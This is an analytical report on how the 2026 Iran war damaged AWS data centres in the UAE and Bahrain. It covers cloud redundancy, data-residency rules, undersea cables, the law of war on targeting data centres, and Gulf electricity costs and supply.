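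*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian 2026) concludes that standard methods of cloud redundancy failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. That describes the result fairly, though AWS had promised only that S3 would survive the loss of one zone, and it did. Customers mistook protection against the loss of one zone for protection against the loss of a region, and did not pay for anything more. AWS made this mistake easier by selling zones as the normal way to keep an application running.

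### Copies in distant regions

The customers who fared best already had working systems in another region. MongoDB told its users on 2 March that those with databases spread over several regions might see "little to no impact". For databases that had lost their majority, it suggested adding new members in a healthy region so that enough copies could agree again.

A company can prepare for an outage in several ways, and those that restore service faster cost more. The cheapest is to send regular backups abroad and rebuild from them after a disaster. Rebuilding may take hours or days, and anything recorded since the last backup is lost. A standby system that is continuously updated can take over in minutes. Running the full application in two regions all the time is quicker still, but it can nearly double the bill, and the software has to handle conflicting changes made in the two regions.

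Distance limits all of these. The Gulf is roughly 5,000 kilometres from western Europe, and a signal needs at least 50 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre and back. Actual cable routes are longer. Few companies will make every transaction wait that long, so those that copy data to a distant region usually do so with a slight lag. If the first region suddenly fails, the last few seconds of data may be lost, which for most businesses is a small loss compared with losing everything.

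AI data centres are harder to back up because their most valuable asset is computing capacity. A finished model is easy to protect. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in about half an hour. But no one keeps hundreds of megawatts of expensive chips idle in case a Gulf site fails. AWS's European regions had room for banks and delivery apps because these were small by its standards. If a company ran a large share of its inference in Abu Dhabi and the site failed, it would have to slow its service or turn customers away. Training there would stop too, though engineers could resume it elsewhere once they found enough chips.

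### Laws that keep data at home

Some customers could not simply follow AWS's advice, because data-residency rules require organisations to store certain information inside a country, usually to protect privacy or to keep it within reach of that country's courts and regulators. The UAE's 2019 law on health data prohibits storing or transferring such data abroad unless an exception applies. The UAE's central bank requires banks to keep their main record of confidential customer data in the country. AWS told customers to choose a new region that suited their "data residency requirements" and left each customer to work out what the law allowed.

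These rules were one reason to build cloud regions in the Gulf. A hospital or bank that had to keep its data in the UAE could use AWS only if AWS had data centres there. When those data centres failed, these customers had the fewest alternatives. They could use another company's data centre in the same country or their own machines, but both left the data exposed to the same war.

Governments can allow their data to be stored abroad. A week before Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine's parliament changed its rules to let public bodies move data to the cloud, and AWS helped move much of it out of the country. Estonia keeps copies of important state records in Luxembourg, in a "data embassy" under Estonian control. Both countries accepted that a copy abroad could serve national sovereignty better than one at home that an enemy might destroy.

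It is hard to tell how much harm the Gulf's rules did in 2026. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain* notes that AWS has not disclosed how many customers permanently lost data or how much they lost. Some customers probably stayed for legal reasons, and others because moving was expensive or they expected a quick repair. AWS encouraged that expectation with its first forecasts, which on 1 March put recovery in the UAE only several hours away.

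### Service in late 2026

Neither region had returned to normal by 18 November, when Sentivel's copy of the status page still listed both under "Major outage". AWS had suspended the relevant billing in the spring. AWS said in a notice on 30 April that some applications in the UAE still worked but that the region could not support customers reliably.

Bahrain's customers will wait longer for news. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS has promised them an update in early 2027 but has given no reopening date. AWS also said it remained committed to Bahrain "in the long term", which could mean a small region, a late reopening or a new site.

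Customers' own status pages can make the situation look better than it is. On 3 September MongoDB marked its incident as resolved, but explained in the same entry that the problem was continuing and that it had made the change to tidy up the page. In April Kong had directed its Middle East users to Europe, India, Australia or the United States. Companies like these in practice recovered outside the Gulf, and they will need a reason to return.

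### Undersea cables

Moving a workload abroad makes its users in the Gulf depend on undersea cables, which carry nearly all data between continents. The cables matter even more to the AI plans, because a data centre in Abu Dhabi can serve customers in Europe, Asia and Africa only if their requests can reach it. The cables did not cause the AWS outages, which AWS attributed to damage at its buildings.

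The Gulf's geography concentrates its cables in two narrow passages. Cables that reach Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait by sea run through the Strait of Hormuz. The UAE can avoid the strait because it also has a coast on the Gulf of Oman, where cables can land and continue overland to Dubai and Abu Dhabi. Most cables from the region to Europe pass through the Red Sea, which has Yemen on one side of its southern entrance.

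Damage to undersea cables in the Red Sea in February 2024 showed the danger. Houthi missiles hit a cargo ship, the Rubymar, and its crew dropped anchor and abandoned it. As the ship drifted, its anchor probably cut the three cables that failed soon afterwards, AAE-1, EIG and Seacom. HGC, a telecoms company in Hong Kong, estimated that the damage affected a quarter of the traffic between Asia and Europe. Operators sent data by other routes, and most users noticed slower connections at worst, but the repairs took months. More cuts near Jeddah in September 2025 slowed internet access in the UAE and traffic on Microsoft's cloud.

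Cable networks cope with such damage because they have many routes, but spare capacity is limited and the routes share the same two passages. Repairs are also unusually difficult in a war, because a repair ship has to stay almost still for days while its crew lifts and joins the broken ends. In waters with mines and regular attacks on shipping, owners may refuse to send a ship and insurers may refuse to cover it, so several minor breaks could build up into a serious shortage of capacity.

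New cables would add capacity, but the largest project has stalled. Meta and a group of telecoms companies are building 2Africa, a 45,000-kilometre system around Africa with a branch called Pearls into the Gulf and on to Pakistan and India. The group announced in November 2025 that the main system was complete except for a stretch in the southern Red Sea. The war then held up work on the Gulf branch. Overland cables through Saudi Arabia towards Jordan, or through Iraq towards Turkey, could avoid both straits, but they would cross several borders and be within range of the same missiles and drones.

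## Why Iran named data centres as targets, and what the law of war says

Iran's reasons for attacking Amazon's data centres changed as the war went on. In March the IRGC said the buildings supported the American war effort. In July it presented another strike as retaliation for an American bombing. By the autumn, Iranian officials were openly calling data centres economic targets. The differences matter legally because the law of war allows attacks on things that help an enemy fight, but not on things that would merely be expensive to lose.

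### From military targets to economic ones

After the first strikes, Iran's Fars News Agency said the purpose of the Bahrain attack was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, Kahn reports. On 11 March Tasnim published a list of further targets of what it called "enemy technology infrastructure". *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, counts 29 sites: six belonging to IBM, five each to Amazon and Microsoft, four to Google, and three each to Nvidia, Oracle and the software company Palantir. The sites were in Israel, Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE, and several were offices.

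*'Enemy technology infrastructure'* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Tasnim chose most of the sites because they developed AI or coordinated cloud services in the region. Tasnim accused only four sites, all offices of Oracle, IBM or Google, of providing infrastructure for "military entities". Gizmodo reports that the list followed an Israeli attack on a bank in Tehran, and that a spokesperson linked to the IRGC also named American and Israeli banks in the region as targets.

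On 31 March the IRGC made a more specific accusation, calling American technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. It named 18 companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Palantir, Boeing, Tesla and Abu Dhabi's G42, and threatened to strike one of their facilities for every further assassination in Iran. Amazon was not on the list, but Iran hit its Bahrain operation the next day. The IRGC called that strike its first action against "espionage" firms, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026).

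On 3 April Iran threatened Stargate UAE, the 1 GW first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, which is being built for OpenAI. In a video, the Iranian military spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari said that if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, Iran would destroy energy and communications infrastructure in Israel, along with "similar companies in the region with American shareholders", as quoted in Tom's Guide. The video then zooms in on the Stargate site. The Next Web (2026) gives the caption as "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google", apparently a reference to the blurred satellite view shown first.

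The threats continued after the heavy fighting stopped. In October Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that Iran could attack cables, data centres and AI facilities across the region, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026). He later told CNN that Iran had a list of American economic targets to attack if the war resumed. He mentioned AI data centres and predicted an American crisis worse than the Great Depression, as TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* reported on 3 December. TechSpot rejects the prediction but expects sustained attacks to harm the region's own economies.

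### What American forces run on commercial clouds

Iran's general claim about American technology companies has some substance. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share a Pentagon contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to supply computing for military operations. According to Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry*, the United States has acknowledged using two AI systems for decisions in the Iran war: Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, and Maven, Palantir's system for targeting and logistics.

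Claude works inside Maven, and *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* summarises a Washington Post report that the two together helped select more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Human analysts check the system's output in life-and-death cases. The article also reports that the US military uses AWS to run the unclassified version of Claude. This supports the claim that American AI companies help select targets, but it does not show that they helped plan assassinations.

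The link to the buildings in the UAE and Bahrain is much weaker. The Pentagon requires cloud contractors to keep its data in the United States unless the servers are on military premises or an official approves an exception, as Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain in their March analysis for Just Security. The Intercept (2026) reports that Microsoft's two Pentagon-only cloud regions are in Iowa and Virginia. Amazon has similar regions but does not disclose their locations.

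Klonowska and Schmitt think any military use of the Gulf sites more likely involved running AI than storing data, because forces in a fast-moving operation want computing nearby. But they know of no public evidence that any military used the damaged buildings for either purpose, or that the strikes interrupted military work.

A data centre may have military uses even if there is no public evidence of them, since armies rarely announce where their software runs and cloud companies cannot always see what customers do with their machines. Even an ordinary data centre in a third country can hold military intelligence. Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025.

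Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for the war. That may be true of AWS as a company, but there is no public evidence that these buildings processed such data.

### Competing explanations of the strikes

*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that Iran may have wanted several effects at once, or simply to show what it could do. Iran could plausibly have meant the March strikes to hinder American operations, since it knew that AWS worked for the Pentagon and may have believed, rightly or wrongly, that some of the work took place nearby.

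A wish to interrupt military computing is a poor explanation for the July missile attack, because the Bahrain region was already down, as BTW Media points out.

A motive of putting economic pressure on the states that host American forces would explain more of Iran's targets. The March attacks stopped banking and delivery apps, and Iran also hit airports, hotels and oil facilities. In July it attacked power and desalination plants in Kuwait, which gets about 90% of its drinking water from desalination. Data centres fit such a campaign. Georgia Tech's analysis suggests that Iran may have wanted to unsettle the world economy and attract attention, and that the attack may also have been a symbolic blow against cooperation between the United States and the Gulf.

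A third possibility is that Iran wanted to frighten investors. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran designed the strikes to make company boards ask whether the Gulf was "stable enough to bet on". He thinks the attempt failed because the Gulf still had its capital, cheap energy and location. But he infers the aim from the likely effect and cites no Iranian statement from March. The AWS buildings also handled ordinary cloud work, and Iran is not known to have hit any of the large AI projects.

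The threats are better evidence for Soliman's view. Destroying a half-built Stargate site would have cut off few customers, but showing it in a video could worry the companies paying for it. By October, Iranian state television was saying so openly. Press TV's *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) warned that further American attacks could endanger billions of dollars of investment.

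Most of the threats also came with a condition. Zolfaghari's depended on an American attack on power plants, the IRGC's on further assassinations, and Rezaei's on a return to war. Iran was threatening valuable buildings to influence Washington, which could work only while the buildings were standing. The threats had limited effect. American forces bombed bridges and energy sites in July, and Iran responded in Bahrain without any known attack on Stargate. Iran may have chosen to spare the site, or doubted that it could get through Abu Dhabi's air defences.

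The best explanation is that Iran struck the buildings to apply economic pressure, and filmed another without striking it to bargain with Washington. A military motive for the March strikes remains possible.

### What makes a building a lawful target

The law of armed conflict regulates how each side fights, whoever started the war. Its main rules on targets appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined. The most important of these rules still bind all three countries because they are also customary law, which applies to every state.

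The law of war allows an attacker to target an object only if it is a military objective. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian. A commercial data centre is not military by nature, so its status usually depends on its present use or its purpose, meaning its intended future use.

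Amazon's contract with the Pentagon is therefore not enough to make an Amazon building a target. The building itself has to serve a military, and storing intelligence or running targeting software would easily count. Past work does not count, so an American data centre that once helped to train Claude did not become a target when the Pentagon began using the model. But Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law, told The Intercept that a site could qualify if it were currently training the model for use in military operations.

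Attackers must also assess each object separately, as Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* stresses. A military customer in one AWS data centre would not make the other data centres in its availability zone lawful targets, let alone the whole region.

The attacker must make this judgement before attacking, and on the prevailing view an object counts as civilian if its status is in doubt. Fars's explanation is a problem for Iran because it suggests that Iran attacked the centres to find out what they did, which the law does not allow. The wording may be partly a matter of translation. In The Intercept's version, Iran wanted to "highlight" the centres' role, which would at least mean that it had already decided what that role was.

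### A data centre shared by a bank and an army

An army might rent a twentieth of the servers in a commercial data centre to process drone footage, while banks, shops and a hospital use the rest. Lawyers call such a building a dual-use object, but the term is not a separate legal category. On the prevailing view, the entire building is a military objective, however small the army's share. A minority of lawyers would protect the civilian part if the attacker could identify the military part and hit it alone, which a Shahed drone cannot do when the servers are in the same hall.

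The attacker must then consider proportionality. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be "excessive" compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The United States and Israel do not count harm to the civilian parts of a building, such as the banks' and hospital's servers, if an attacker cannot strike the military parts separately, but the International Committee of the Red Cross does. The American and Israeli interpretation would therefore give Iran more freedom to strike an American company's shared data centre.

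Both views require the attacker to count harm to people in and around the building, and physical harm it could foresee elsewhere. If patients died because the hospital lost access to records, their deaths could count. A customer's trouble checking a bank balance would not count unless it led to something like severe hunger. The law is unsettled on whether lost data counts as damaged property. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the related question of whether military data could itself be a lawful target.

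If an army keeps the same footage in three data centres, destroying one gives its enemy little military advantage and so justifies less civilian harm. Destroying scarce processors that run targeting software could bring a much larger advantage.

The attacker must also take precautions, which means doing what is feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons, tactics and timing that reduce civilian harm. In this example, if a cyber operation could cut off the army's access just as well, Iran would have to consider it before sending a drone. The IRGC's warning to technology workers to leave their offices might count as a precaution, but a warning does not make a civilian building a lawful target.

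States that use commercial clouds have duties too. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that armed forces could use their own data centres, as South Korea does, or the self-contained modules that Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If they must share data centres with civilians, they could at least keep military work separate from health and banking data. But an army's failure to do this does not release its enemy from the rules on proportionality and precaution.

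### Whether the Amazon strikes were lawful

In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers (2026) of Queen's University Belfast give the harshest verdict, that the strikes were likely war crimes. They find no sign that the UAE and Bahrain sites did military AI work or were going to. They add that even if the sites had been dual-use, an attack with explosives could not have been limited to the military servers, so it might still have been indiscriminate.

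The point about missing evidence is strong, but the argument about explosives is more open to dispute. If military use makes the whole building a target, hitting all of it is not automatically indiscriminate, and the main question is whether the attack was proportionate. Proving a war crime would also require evidence of what the Iranian commanders knew and intended. SMEX, a digital-rights group, argues more broadly that data centres should not be lawful targets, and urges governments and companies to take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets. Its position goes further than the present rules, which contain no special exemption for data centres.

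Other specialists accept that a commercial data centre can be a lawful target. Kalpouzos puts centres that support the Pentagon's cloud contract in the same category as those used mainly for military work. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) says the case for treating a data centre as a military objective becomes "a serious one" if it materially supports intelligence, planning or targeting, but that this does not make these strikes lawful. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the strikes were unlawful if the buildings had no present or nearly certain future military use. If the buildings had such a use, too little is public to judge whether the strikes were proportionate. On the evidence available, Iran has not justified the March attacks.

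The July strikes are even harder to defend. A military objective becomes civilian again when its military use ends and there is no good reason to expect that use to resume. Even if an army had used the Bahrain cloud region before it went offline, Iran would have needed reliable evidence in July that an army was about to use it again.

Iran instead called the July attack retaliation for the bombing at Darkhovin, as it had called the April attack retaliation for assassinations. The law recognises reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to force an enemy to stop its own violations. The Protocol bans them against civilian objects, but the United States disputes that this ban binds states outside the treaty. Even without the ban, a state must first demand that the violations stop, give a warning and exhaust other means, and its response must be proportionate and aimed at the state responsible.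 Just Security's July article says that the exchanges between Iran and its enemies have not met these conditions, and that Iran cannot punish Kuwait for American violations. The same reasoning should protect Bahrain, although Iran can argue that Amazon is American, which it cannot say of a Kuwaiti water plant.

Economic pressure is not a lawful reason for an attack either, because the advantage gained has to be military. Frightening investors or pushing a government towards negotiations does not qualify. The United States has a looser standard than most countries and accepts attacks on "war-sustaining" assets, such as oil exports that pay for an enemy's forces. Even by that standard, Iran would have to show that a Gulf data centre's income helped to sustain the American war effort.

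The same tests apply to attacks on Iran. Moffet and Travers write that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, but they find too little information to say whether these attacks were war crimes. On 11 March a strike hit a data centre linked to Bank Sepah that held salary records for the IRGC and the Iranian army, according to CSIS. The strike disrupted soldiers' pay and the bank's online services. A payroll system is more closely connected to an army than a food-delivery app is, but lawyers could still dispute whether delaying soldiers' pay gives an attacker a definite military advantage.

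The legal answer could also affect who pays for the damage. Tech Policy Press points to the Cuba Submarine Telegraph case, in which a private company sought compensation from the United States for property destroyed in wartime. The company's contracts obliged it to carry Spanish government messages. The tribunal ruled that a state owes nothing for property it destroys in a legitimate act of war. Iran could use this precedent against a claim by Amazon, but only if it could show that the buildings were lawful targets.

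## Electricity: price, supply and cooling

Cheap electricity was one of the Gulf's strongest attractions for AI companies. Gulf governments set electricity prices, and most of their power stations burn gas from the region's own fields, so electricity prices need not follow the price of oil. Oil rose by more than half after the Strait of Hormuz closed, which some news reports took as a sign that Gulf power was becoming expensive too. The war did more harm to the supply of electricity than to its price, because it shut oil wells that also produce gas and damaged gas plants and power stations.

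### Why Gulf power is cheap

State energy companies have traditionally sold gas to power stations well below the market price. Alexander explains that even where governments are cutting this subsidy, gas stays cheap by international standards because it costs little to produce. State-owned companies also control most generation and transmission, so a large customer can sign a long-term supply contract and know roughly what it will pay.

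Solar and wind power are cheaper still. In a Saudi auction in October 2025, the winning bid for a 1.4 GW solar plant at Najran was 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the second-lowest price ever for solar. A 1.5 GW wind farm at Dawadmi set a world record for the lowest wind price, at 1.3 cents. These prices cover only the electricity the plants produce when the sun shines or the wind blows, but a data centre also needs power when neither is available.

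Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewable energy company, is building a plant that combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with a 19 gigawatt-hour (GWh) battery, and plans to finish it in 2027. The plant will deliver up to 1 GW around the clock, according to MESIA's *World Future Energy Summit 2026 to spotlight potential of AI*. That takes 24 GWh a day, which the panels would produce in less than five hours at full output. By day the panels supply customers and charge the battery, which can supply 1 GW for 19 hours when full. Masdar first planned to use the electricity to make hydrogen and ammonia for export, but most of it will now go to data centres.

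The UAE also has the Barakah nuclear plant, which Alexander estimates cost about $5 billion per gigawatt, less than a third as much as the newest American reactor. Masdar's project costs $6 billion for about a gigawatt of steady output, according to MEED's *UAE data centre policy highlights AI-energy nexus*. A gas plant is far cheaper to build, but it needs gas for as long as it runs. The 1 GW Al Dhafra plant, which Abu Dhabi's power company TAQA is building to supply data centres, costs about 3.6 billion dirhams ($1 billion), according to Zawya's *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing for the 1 GW Al Dhafra*.

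### What a large customer pays

Published prices for Gulf electricity differ by a factor of two. The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom* puts industrial power at about 11 US cents per kWh, compared with 25 to 40 cents in parts of Europe. Latitude Media, an American energy news site, puts it at 5 to 6 cents in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Oxford Economics' *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale* gives 5 to 7 cents for Riyadh and Abu Dhabi.

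The higher figure probably comes from a retail average. *United Arab Emirates electricity prices*, from GlobalPetrolPrices, lists a business price of $0.110 per kWh for June 2025, including taxes and fees, based on utilities in both Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Electricity costs more in Dubai. The *Slab Tariff* of DEWA, Dubai's utility, lists 38 fils (hundredths of a dirham) per kWh for heavy users. A fuel surcharge raised this to 44 fils in June 2026, or about 12 US cents before tax.

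The largest projects are in Abu Dhabi, where the price is much lower. TAQA Distribution's *Utility Tariff 2025* (2025) sets a rate of 23.1 fils, or 6.3 cents, for customers connected directly to the high-voltage transmission network, as a site of several hundred megawatts normally would be. Industrial customers using more than 1 MW on the local network pay 27 fils for most of the year, but 36.6 fils (about 10 cents) between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. from June to September, when air conditioning strains the grid.

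The 6.3-cent rate may expire too soon to benefit most of the planned campus. It runs until the end of 2027, and TAQA Distribution intends to replace it with one that varies by time of day. MENA TECH reports that Abu Dhabi is also preparing a separate tariff for data centres, to match growth in computing with the investment the power system needs. This suggests that data centres will pay more of the cost of new power stations and lines.

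### Power usage effectiveness and the annual bill

A low price per kWh overstates the Gulf's advantage, because its data centres use more electricity for the same amount of computing. The industry measures this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. Cooling usually accounts for most of the excess above a perfect score of 1.0, and losses in transformers and batteries add to it. Alexander cites Uptime Institute averages of about 1.8 for the Gulf and 1.54 for the world. The average Gulf site therefore uses about 17% more electricity than the world average for the same computing, mainly because of the heat.

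If a data centre's computers draw 1 GW continuously for a year, they use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). A Gulf site with a PUE of 1.8 would use 15.8 TWh in total, which would cost $1.73 billion at $0.11 per kWh. A European site with a PUE of 1.54 would use 13.5 TWh, but at $0.25 per kWh its electricity would cost $3.37 billion. The Gulf price would have to rise to about $0.21 per kWh for the two bills to be equal.

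| Location and price | Price per kWh | PUE | Electricity per year | Annual bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, retail business average | $0.11 | 1.8 | 15.8 TWh | $1.73 billion |
| Abu Dhabi, transmission tariff | $0.063 | 1.8 | 15.8 TWh | $0.99 billion |
| United States, typical industrial price | $0.085 | 1.54 | 13.5 TWh | $1.15 billion |
| Europe, lower price | $0.25 | 1.54 | 13.5 TWh | $3.37 billion |
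| Europe, higher price | $0.40 | 1.54 | 13.5 TWh | $5.40 billion |

The Gulf's main competitor for AI data centres is the United States, where electricity costs are much closer to the Gulf's. Latitude Media describes Gulf power as roughly half the American price, but American industrial customers pay 8 to 9 cents on average. Compared with that average, Abu Dhabi's price could rise by only about one cent before its advantage disappeared. The best new American data centres have a PUE of around 1.2, which would cut the American bill in the table to about $0.9 billion, less than Abu Dhabi's.

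New sites in the Gulf should also have a lower PUE than the regional average, which includes many older, air-cooled buildings. Alexander reports that liquid cooling can cut the electricity used for cooling by about 40%. If nearly all of the Gulf's overhead is cooling, this would lower a PUE of 1.8 to about 1.5.

Electricity is also a fairly small part of the cost of AI computing. Soliman estimates that building 1 GW costs $30–50 billion. Spread over five years, that is $6–10 billion a year, several times the electricity bill in Abu Dhabi. Saving $160 million a year compared with an average American site would not persuade many companies to build in a war zone, though saving $2 billion or more compared with Europe might. The Next Web reports that OpenAI paused its British Stargate project because industrial power in Britain costs more than four times as much as in the United States. For American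 companies, the bigger attraction was that the Gulf could supply gigawatts soon, while sites at home waited years for a grid connection.

### The oil shock and the 30% rise in "gas prices"

Brent crude rose from about $72 a barrel before the war to nearly $120, according to The Next Web, and briefly went higher. Higher oil prices do not automatically raise the cost of electricity from domestic gas, because power stations buy the gas at state-set prices and the wells cost no more to run.

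The Next Web also says that UAE gas prices "jumped 30% for consumers in April", and treats this as a warning for data centres. The figure almost certainly refers to petrol, which Americans call gas. Gulf Today (2026) reported that the official price of Super 98 petrol rose from 2.59 to 3.39 dirhams a litre in April, an increase of 31%. Two other grades rose by 32% and 33%. Power stations do not burn petrol, so the rise is not evidence that electricity became more expensive.

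Diesel matters more to data centres than petrol because their backup generators use it. Its price rose by 72% in the same month, from 2.72 to 4.69 dirhams a litre. A large generator produces about 4 kWh from a litre, so the fuel cost of backup power rose from around 19 to 32 US cents per kWh. Operators run these generators only for tests and during power failures, which limits the effect on their annual costs. Diesel had fallen to 3.80 dirhams by August, according to Gulf News (2026).

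There is no good evidence that the war raised electricity prices for large users in Abu Dhabi, and the fixed transmission tariff should have protected the largest of them. Dubai's customers have less protection, because DEWA adjusts its surcharge to the cost of fuel for its power stations. But the whole surcharge in June was only 6 fils (1.6 cents), so even if the war had caused all of it, Dubai's price would still have been far below Europe's.

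Europe's benchmark gas price rose too, and by 3 March it was about €55 per megawatt-hour, 77% higher than the day before the war, according to OSW, a Polish research institute. At a typical gas plant, that increase adds more than 4 euro cents to the fuel cost of each kWh of electricity. The war therefore probably widened the gap between Gulf and European electricity prices, at least at first.

### Trapped gas and shut wells

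Some analysts expected the strait's closure to make Gulf power even cheaper. David Bellman of SynMax, an American energy data company, told EnterpriseAM in *The AI race continues at full speed in the GCC* that energy products that could not be exported would add to domestic supply. Data centres can use that energy despite the closure because their output leaves by cable rather than by ship.

This is most plausible in Qatar, whose gas does not depend on oil production. Qatar is also likely to remain dependent on the strait. Its energy minister, Saad al-Kaabi, said in May that the country would probably not build a route for its liquefied natural gas (LNG) around Hormuz, according to the Middle East Institute's *MENA Energy Recap Q2 2026* (2026). But data centres could use only a little of the trapped gas. Assuming a modern gas plant, the 1 GW of computers in the example above would need about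 2.8 billion cubic metres a year, or 2–3% of Qatar's normal LNG exports, which OSW puts at 112–115 billion cubic metres.

But when the strait is open, gas burned for electricity could be exported instead. At the European price of early March, the gas for that data centre would have sold for about €1.6 billion, before the cost of liquefying and shipping it. Selling the electricity at Abu Dhabi's transmission tariff would bring in only about $1 billion. A government can keep selling power at that price, but it gives up more export income as gas prices rise.

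In the other Gulf states, the closure reduced the gas supply. According to MEES, a newsletter on Middle Eastern energy, all of them rely to some extent on associated gas, which comes up with oil from the same wells. Because tankers were stuck, storage tanks filled and producers had to shut wells, losing the gas as well as the oil. Oil & Gas Journal's *From Strait of Hormuz disruption to energy market realignment* cites an American government estimate that Middle Eastern producers shut in an average of 10.5 million barrels a day in April.

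A huge blackout in Iraq, which is outside the Gulf Cooperation Council, showed in early March how quickly this could happen. Cuts in oil output apparently stopped the gas supply to the Rumaila power plant near Basra, and the plant's sudden shutdown caused the blackout, according to The National's *War energy implications put Gulf logistics to the test* (2026). The same article describes the Gulf states' power systems as stronger, partly because their grids are linked and can share electricity in an emergency.

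Kuwait relies on associated gas and imported LNG to generate electricity, and it lost much of both during the war. In June its power plants received 310 million cubic feet of gas a day, about half as much as a year earlier, even though gas production had more than tripled from its low point as tankers began running through the Strait of Hormuz again. MEES concludes that the grid stayed stable only because the war had reduced demand and Kuwait's neighbours sent electricity.

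Saudi Arabia could burn other fuels in place of gas. It shut more than 3 million barrels a day of oil production and lost the gas produced with that oil, so analysts expected its power stations to use more imported fuel oil over the summer, according to Reuters' *Saudi Arabia Turns to Fuel Oil for Power as Gas Supply Tightens*. Fuel oil is dirtier and more expensive than gas. Because the state controls electricity prices, the government or its companies would bear the extra cost first, and data centres would pay more only if the tariff later rose.

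MEES judged in June that the UAE was relatively secure because of its mix of power sources. Its nuclear and solar plants need no gas, and about 2 billion cubic feet of gas a day arrives from Qatar through the Dolphin pipeline, which also serves Oman. MEES calls this supply vital for the UAE's power plants.

When the UAE, Saudi Arabia and others blockaded Qatar in 2017, Qatar kept sending gas to the UAE through the Dolphin pipeline. Its foreign minister guessed that Qatari gas produced 30–40% of the UAE's electricity and 80% of Dubai's, according to MEED's *Qatar will not halt Dolphin pipeline gas supply*. The national share must be lower now that the Barakah nuclear plant is running, but an important part of the UAE's power still depends on this single pipeline from Ras Laffan, a Qatari industrial city that Iran has bombed.

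### Strikes on gas plants and power stations

Iranian drones forced the world's largest LNG plant, at Ras Laffan, to close at the start of March. *Fallout* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that further attacks on 18 March damaged two of its 14 LNG trains, the production lines that chill gas into liquid. The Circuit's *Gulf energy companies move to keep oil and gas flowing* puts the loss at 17% of Qatar's export capacity. Alexander expects repairs to take at least three years, and Bloomberg's *Strikes on Qatar’s LNG Crown Jewel Reshape the Future of Gas* (2026) gives an estimate of up to five. The damage costs Qatar export income, but its own power stations can keep running because they burn gas that never passes through the LNG trains.

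In the UAE, the attacks came closer to the electricity supply. The Habshan gas-processing plant in Abu Dhabi is one of the largest of its kind and can process 6.1 billion cubic feet a day. ADNOC Gas, the state-controlled company that runs it, meets 60% of the UAE's gas needs, according to *UAE President chairs ADNOC Board of Directors meeting at Habshan Complex* (2025) on the UAE President's website. On 3 April, falling fragments from intercepted Iranian weapons started two fires at Habshan, killing one person and injuring four. A second incident followed on 8 April.

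By May ADNOC Gas had restored 60% of Habshan's capacity and aimed to restore 80% by the end of the year and all of it in 2027, according to The National's *Adnoc Gas aims to restore 80% of Habshan capacity* (2026). Supply was back to 85% by 10 August, ahead of that target, according to The National's *Adnoc Gas second quarter net income slumps on war disruptions* (2026). The company says it met domestic demand throughout, according to Zawya's *ADNOC Gas said full operations at Habshan complex set to resume*. The UAE therefore lost a large part of its main gas plant without a known national power shortage, though the damage came in April, before the summer peak.

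The Barakah nuclear plant does not need gas, but it produces about a quarter of the UAE's electricity at a single site. On 17 May a drone hit an electrical generator outside its inner security fence and started a fire, and Unit 3 lost its outside power supply. Reactors need electricity to pump cooling water over their fuel even after they shut down, so operators used emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026) calls this the first known case of a military attack cutting off outside power to a working commercial reactor. Nobody was hurt and radiation levels stayed normal.

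UAE officials said the drones had come from Iraq, which suggests that militias allied with Iran sent them, but nobody has independently confirmed this. UN News' *UN underscores protection of nuclear sites following drone strike on Emirati plant* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, welcomed the return of outside power the next day as "an important step for nuclear safety". A strike could affect data centres even without releasing radiation. If the UAE shut all four reactors as a precaution, it would have to replace 5.6 GW at short notice, more than the whole Abu Dhabi campus is meant to use.

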